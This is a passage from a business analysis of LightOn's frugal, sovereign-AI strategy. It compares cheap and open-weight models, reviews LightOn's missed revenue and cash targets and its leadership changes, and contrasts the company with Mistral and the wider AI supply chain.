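Large companies also sell cheap models. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) compares two of Meta's models on an index that combines many tests. The larger, Muse Wonder, scores 44 and costs $6.95 per task. Muse Ember scores 36 and costs $0.14, or about four-fifths of the score for a fiftieth of the cost. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 also scores 36 but costs $0.41. GLM-5.3-Flash leads the document comparison but scores only 28 on this index, so a business that mostly processes documents may have little use for the most capable model.

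Daudet was right that a cheaper model can do much of the work. The trouble for LightOn is that Meta sells one. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends Muse Ember for extraction and long document parsing, which is LightOn's field. Muse Ember's main weakness is factual knowledge. It answers only 21 percent of the questions on a test of facts correctly, mostly because it declines to answer 64 percent. This does little harm in a retrieval system, where a model that declines to answer when it lacks the facts is safer than one that guesses.

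LightOn can hardly win on computing costs either, because they are trivial with either model for a company with a million pages to read. LightOn measured about 475 tokens per English page. At Meta's price of $0.50 per million output tokens, the text of a million pages would cost about $240, plus the charge for input. LightOnOCR-2 would need two days on one GPU, which would cost roughly $100 at the hourly price DeepSeek assumed.

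Artificial Analysis lists Muse Ember as available only through Meta's API and coding tool, so customers cannot run it on their own computers. A hospital that is not allowed to send records outside cannot use it at any price and can only choose among models it can run itself.

### Building on open-weight models

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for the best US one, Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The true lag is probably longer, because the leading companies have stronger models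 that they have not released.

A company like LightOn can therefore offer its customers a model close to the frontier without paying to train it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation, and that this will increase investment in efficient, specialized ones.

The models that trail the frontier by only three months are very large, though. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Storing them at two bytes each takes 70 GPUs with 80 GB of memory, and even at half a byte each it takes 18. A ministry might pay for that, but a mid-sized manufacturer won't. Most on-premises customers will use much smaller models, which trail the frontier by more than three months on difficult work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says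 that closed models have an advantage on tasks that would take a person eight to twelve hours, and that open models do just as well on shorter ones. But that estimate relies on data in which a task counts as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, which is too low a standard for work such as payroll.

Neither of Raschka's two leaders is European, and the better one is Chinese. Running it on-premises keeps the documents in the building, but the customer can't check what went into the training, and some defense buyers may refuse a Chinese model on principle. Those buyers would have to accept the six-month lag of the best US model. The supply also depends on decisions made outside Europe. Moonshot or Amazon could keep its next model closed, and Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. Customers would keep the models they had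 already downloaded, but those would fall further behind with every new closed release.

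## What the results of LightOn and Mistral show about where money is made

Open-weight models let a small company sell software without training the model inside it, but that only helps if customers pay enough for the software. So far LightOn is well behind the targets it gave investors when it listed in November 2024.

| | Target at the listing | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| ARR, end of 2024 | roughly double July's €0.9 million | about €1.2 million |
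| ARR, end of 2025 | €6 million | €1.9 million |
| EBITDA and free cash flow in 2026 | positive | −€3.1 million (adjusted) and −€5.1 million in the first half |
| ARR, end of 2027 | about €35 million | €1.9 million in June 2026 |
| Revenue in 2027 | about €40 million | €1.74 million in 2025, €1.07 million in the first half of 2026 |

(EBITDA is a company's profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs and investment.)

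To reach its 2027 target, LightOn would have to multiply its June 2026 ARR by 18 in eighteen months, or double it about every four months. The last doubling took about a year and a half. Quartr's *LightOn (ALTAI) H1 2025 earnings summary* still lists the €40 million goal, although LightOn had by then cut its ARR target for 2025. A year later, Quartr's summary gave the aim for 2027 as "industrialised deployments", with no sales figure.

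### From one large customer to many small ones

LightOn's revenue was €8 million in 2023, largely from one client's custom models. It fell to €1.13 million in 2024 as the company moved to subscriptions for Paradigm, according to Quartr's *LightOn (ALTAI) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). A custom model brings in one large payment, and then the supplier has to find another customer of that size. Subscription payments are smaller at first but continue for as long as the customer renews.

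LightOn's license revenue rose from €538,000 in 2024 to €1.495 million in 2025, while revenue from Forge, its custom-model business, fell from €455,000 to €127,000, according to Quartr's *LightOn (ALTAI) Q4 2025 TU earnings summary*. Licenses made up 86 percent of revenue in 2025. Daudet later told Reltgen that LightOn's business was mainly consulting. That does not match these accounts, though consulting may well have taken up more of the employees' time than its share of revenue suggests.

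LightOn's revenue grew by 54% in 2025 (*FY 2025 Revenue up by 54%*, 2026), but from a very low base, and was still little more than a fifth of its 2023 level. This is awkward for Daudet's argument, because LightOn earned the most when it helped a rich client build large models, and far less once it focused on selling economical AI to ordinary businesses. He could fairly answer that the client paid for the computing, so LightOn was never trying to outspend anyone. A company that depends on one client can also lose most of its revenue within a year, as LightOn did.

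LightOn's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 51 percent higher than a year earlier, but only about 4 percent higher than the roughly €1.03 million it took in the second half of 2025. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) did not grow in the first half of 2026, according to Quartr's *LightOn (ALTAI) Q2 2026 TU earnings summary*. Subscriptions worth €1.9 million a year bring in about €0.95 million in six months, close to the €849,000 of license sales that LightOn recorded. Unless it adds subscriptions, its license revenue will soon stop growing too.

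ARR stayed flat because new contracts only made up for expired ones, according to a report by the news service Zonebourse that LV62870 (2026) copied to an investors' forum in *LightOn : perspectives de trésorerie*. Some of the expired contracts may have been short pilots that nobody expected to last. If they were ordinary subscriptions, the problem is more serious than slow sales, because customers who had the product chose not to keep it.

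### Waiting for chips

LightOn cut its ARR target for 2025 twice. In September 2025 it lowered the target from €6 million to between €3 million and €4 million, which Quartr attributes to long sales cycles. In December it lowered the target to about €2 million, blaming a shortage of high-end GPUs in *Adjustment of ARR target for FY 2025* (2025). Its core customers want to own their equipment, and when they could not get the GPUs, they postponed their projects and did not sign. LightOn also dropped its goal of positive EBITDA and free cash flow for 2026, though it still expected to become profitable at the end of that year.

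The explanation is plausible, and it fits Daudet's 2022 warning about access to chips. But it is a strange problem for a seller of frugal AI, because an 8-billion-parameter model fits easily on one GPU, and LightOn said in the same release that it had already developed versions for more accessible cards. A ministry with thousands of users needs more than one GPU, so the shortage probably delayed some contracts, but it is unlikely to account for two-thirds of the original target. By July 2026, the reasons in Zonebourse's report included customers' budget choices and tension in the Middle East as well as GPUs.

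LightOn's other answer to the shortage was a hybrid service. Customers keep their documents on their own premises, and the model runs on GPUs that LightOn operates in a French data center belonging to its partner Oreus. LightOn says those machines store no data, but the relevant extracts still have to leave the customer's premises briefly because the model needs them to answer. That rules out defense customers with isolated networks, though a bank may accept it. The service also raises LightOn's costs, because the company pays for the computing and has to earn the money back from its fees.

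The company has since moved further toward the cloud. In October 2026 it launched LightOn Suite, a platform for building AI applications with a company's data, on the French provider Scaleway's cloud, according to Euronext's list of company announcements (2026). Five days earlier it had released LightOnOCR-3, its next generation of document-reading models. In 2022 Daudet complained that European clouds offered no GPUs good enough for LightOn's models, so the choice of Scaleway suggests that at least this obstacle has shrunk.

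### Cash

LightOn made a net loss of €7.4 million in 2025, more than four times its revenue. Its net cash fell from €11.9 million to €3.8 million over the year, and it used another €5.1 million in the first half of 2026. Its net loss for those six months was smaller than the cash it used, at €3.96 million, partly because accounting rules let LightOn count €1.62 million of its own development work as income because the work created an asset, even though it still had to pay the employees who did it.

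LightOn would have run out of money without new funding. In April 2026 it announced that investors led by Vester Finance would pay €3.7 million for bonds with a nominal value of up to €4 million (LightOn, 2026). It received €2.76 million immediately, and the rest depended on how actively investors traded its shares. Igor Carron, then chief executive, expected the money to last until the end of 2027.

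Holders of the main bonds can convert them into shares at a price as low as 7 percent below the lowest daily average share price of the previous ten trading days. If the share price falls, they get more shares, so the other shareholders own less of the company. At April's price of €4.81, €3 million of bonds would become about 620,000 new shares, on top of the existing 6.4 million. At €4.06, the price on 29 July, the same bonds would become about 740,000.

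The price had dropped by almost a quarter that day. The evening before, three and a half months after the April announcement, LightOn had changed its estimate of when its cash would run out from the end of 2027 to the end of 2026. It was already talking to Vester Finance about more money, and in September it renewed the bond financing for up to another €4 million. Even so, the forecasts behind its half-year accounts rely on cost cuts that began in July, growth from the new products and the sale of a further €1.8 million of bonds. They also include some revenue that was not yet under contract.

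LightOn's shortage of cash also makes it harder to sell to public bodies. In May 2026, Infocom'94, a public IT operator that serves 26 local authorities near Paris, signed a three-year contract with LightOn. Two months later, LightOn said it had enough cash for five more months. Open models and on-premises machines reduce the risk to customers, who would still have their documents and could keep a model running if LightOn failed, but somebody would have to maintain the software. A careful buyer could reasonably choose a supplier with more money, even if LightOn's search worked better.

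### Strategy or execution

There is some demand for what Daudet recommended. About fifteen French public institutions, including ministries, regions and local authorities, were using LightOn's software in daily work by June 2026, according to ABC Bourse's *LightOn déploie son IA souveraine dans une quinzaine d’institutions publiques* (2026), which is based on the company's announcement. The main uses are answering employees' IT questions, searching internal documents and regulations, and analyzing confidential files, such as those on purchasing and social services. The regional council of Île-de-France hopes its assistant will reduce monthly IT support tickets by 30 percent, but there are no results yet.

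But the contracts must be small. Even if these institutions accounted for all of LightOn's ARR, they would each pay an average of about €127,000 a year. LightOn would need about 275 customers paying that much to reach €35 million.

The company's board sees sales as the problem. On 9 July 2026 Carron resigned as chairman, chief executive and director, and LightOn (2026) named Jean-Philippe Baert as chief executive. Baert has spent more than 30 years in business software, including at Salesforce, and has built several sales organizations. The new chair, Marie de Lauzon, praised the technology and said the priority was to "strengthen commercial execution" and turn it into recurring revenue.

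There is good evidence for this view. LightOn's models do well in tests, but its sales outside France came to €20,000 in the first half of 2026. Its listing plan had counted on expansion in Europe and the Middle East. In its April release, LightOn added the situation in the Middle East since February 2026 to its declared risks, but a conflict in the Gulf does not explain why it sold so little in Germany or Spain.

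The same release also showed a management risk. Since Daudet resigned as deputy chief executive in August 2025, Carron had run the company alone. Three months later, he left too. Within a year, LightOn lost both executives who had presented its plan to investors, while it was trying to win customers who take a long time to decide.

Still, a board is more likely to blame its sales team than the business it has chosen, and some of the figures point to the business. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product, was only 28 percent in the first half of 2026. Established software companies often keep 70 to 80 percent. If $L$ is the operating loss and $m$ the gross margin, and other costs stay the same, the extra revenue needed to break even is

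$$\Delta R = \frac{L}{m}$$

To cover its loss of €3.86 million, LightOn would need another €13.8 million of revenue every six months at its present margin, or €4.8 million at a margin of 80 percent. So besides selling better, it would have to install the same product for each new customer with much less work and computing, which it has not yet shown it can do. Its margin fell to 15 percent in the first half of 2025 because of pilot projects and infrastructure costs.

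LightOn's failure to meet its targets shows that they were unrealistic for this company. Another small European company might have succeeded with the same approach if it had steadier management, better partners or easier access to GPUs. Baert, the new chief executive, knows how to sell, but he is also reviewing which customers to target, and the product has changed to LightOn Suite, with a focus on search. If sales recover in 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell whether better selling or the changes in strategy were responsible.

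### Mistral sells to the same customers

Mistral trains its own general-purpose models, which Daudet advised small companies not to do, and investors have funded it to continue. In 2025 ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral at a valuation of €11.7 billion. In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral calls this the largest equity round ever by a European technology company. The €3 billion is about 250 times what LightOn raised in its share offer. LightOn's shares were worth about €31 million in total in April 2026.

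However, Mistral's business extends beyond models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described three parts of its plans to French deputies in May 2026: €1 billion for research and development, a platform for business agents, and computing infrastructure. In its September announcement, Mistral presents models, computing and finished products as one package and promises customers control of their data and systems in much the same terms as LightOn. Mistral says it is the only AI company in the world to offer all of this, which is doubtful because Alibaba also publishes open-weight models and has its own cloud.

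Mistral's business overlaps heavily with LightOn's. Its website is aimed at banks, manufacturers and the public sector, three of the five fields in LightOn's plan. Like LightOn, it sells document reading and custom models, and both companies call their custom-model service Forge. Mistral says it serves more than 125 large companies, including Airbus and HSBC. So big European organizations will buy AI from a French supplier that lets them keep control. LightOn is having trouble at least partly because many of them can buy it from Mistral.

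Mistral trains its own models, so unlike LightOn it can offer these customers a European model and explain how it was trained. This matters to defense buyers that refuse Chinese models. LightOn can also use Mistral's open models, as it did in LightOnOCR-2, but it then depends on a direct competitor to keep publishing them.

Mistral's announcement gives no revenue or profit, and its €21 billion valuation reflects only what investors hope for. Some of those investors also have other reasons to invest. ASML is one of Mistral's customers, and Nvidia sells the chips on which most large models run. One of the round's co-leaders was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which Stanciuc (2026) identifies in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* as the European Commission's. The fund presumably aims to support European independence as well as earn returns.

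Mistral's investors also show the limits of Daudet's reliance on French and European capital. Korea's Samsung Electronics led the September round, and US investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and BlackRock took part. LightOn's founders kept control by raising little money. Mistral accepted foreign shareholders, which its customers seem not to mind, and can now pay for research, computing and a sales force in 20 countries.

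### Who earns the money

An AI system reaches a business through a chain of suppliers. Chip makers sell to cloud companies, which rent computing power to model builders, and firms like LightOn fit the models to a customer's work. In 2025 the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) argued that Europe's opportunity lies in the last part of this chain. If this integration work is scarcer than models, as Daudet's argument implied, model builders should find it hard to charge much.

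Anthropic's revenue is strong evidence that model builders can still charge a great deal. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan, and made an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3 cents for every dollar of revenue. LightOn lost about €3.60 for every euro of revenue in the first half of the year. A young company with few customers always looks bad in such a comparison, so the ratio is weak evidence of which will eventually be more profitable. Anthropic's revenue is more informative because it shows that businesses are paying for closed models on a huge scale, although open ones are only a few months behind.

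Much of that money goes to the owners of chips. Computing power was the main cause of Anthropic's loss and accounts for most of its future spending commitments. LightOn, a much smaller company, lost orders because its customers could not get GPUs. When chips are this scarce, their sellers can raise prices, and everyone further down the supply chain has to pay. ASML, Samsung and Nvidia all make chips or the machines for them, and they have money to invest in Mistral, which will spend part of it on more computing. Cloud companies also earn money from computing but carry more of the risk, because they have to pay for data centers before they know how long customers will need them.

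Model builders and downstream firms also increasingly do the same work. Mistral sends its own specialists to fit models to a customer's work, and Meta markets its cheapest model for reading documents. Both can afford to charge little for integration if it brings in customers for their models, while LightOn has no other business to subsidize such low prices.

Ifri may still be right about Europe, but LightOn may benefit little, because the downstream gains can go to its customers. If the assistant in Île-de-France does cut support tickets by 30 percent, the regional council keeps the savings and LightOn gets a license fee. LightOn would struggle to raise that fee because Mistral and several US companies offer similar software.
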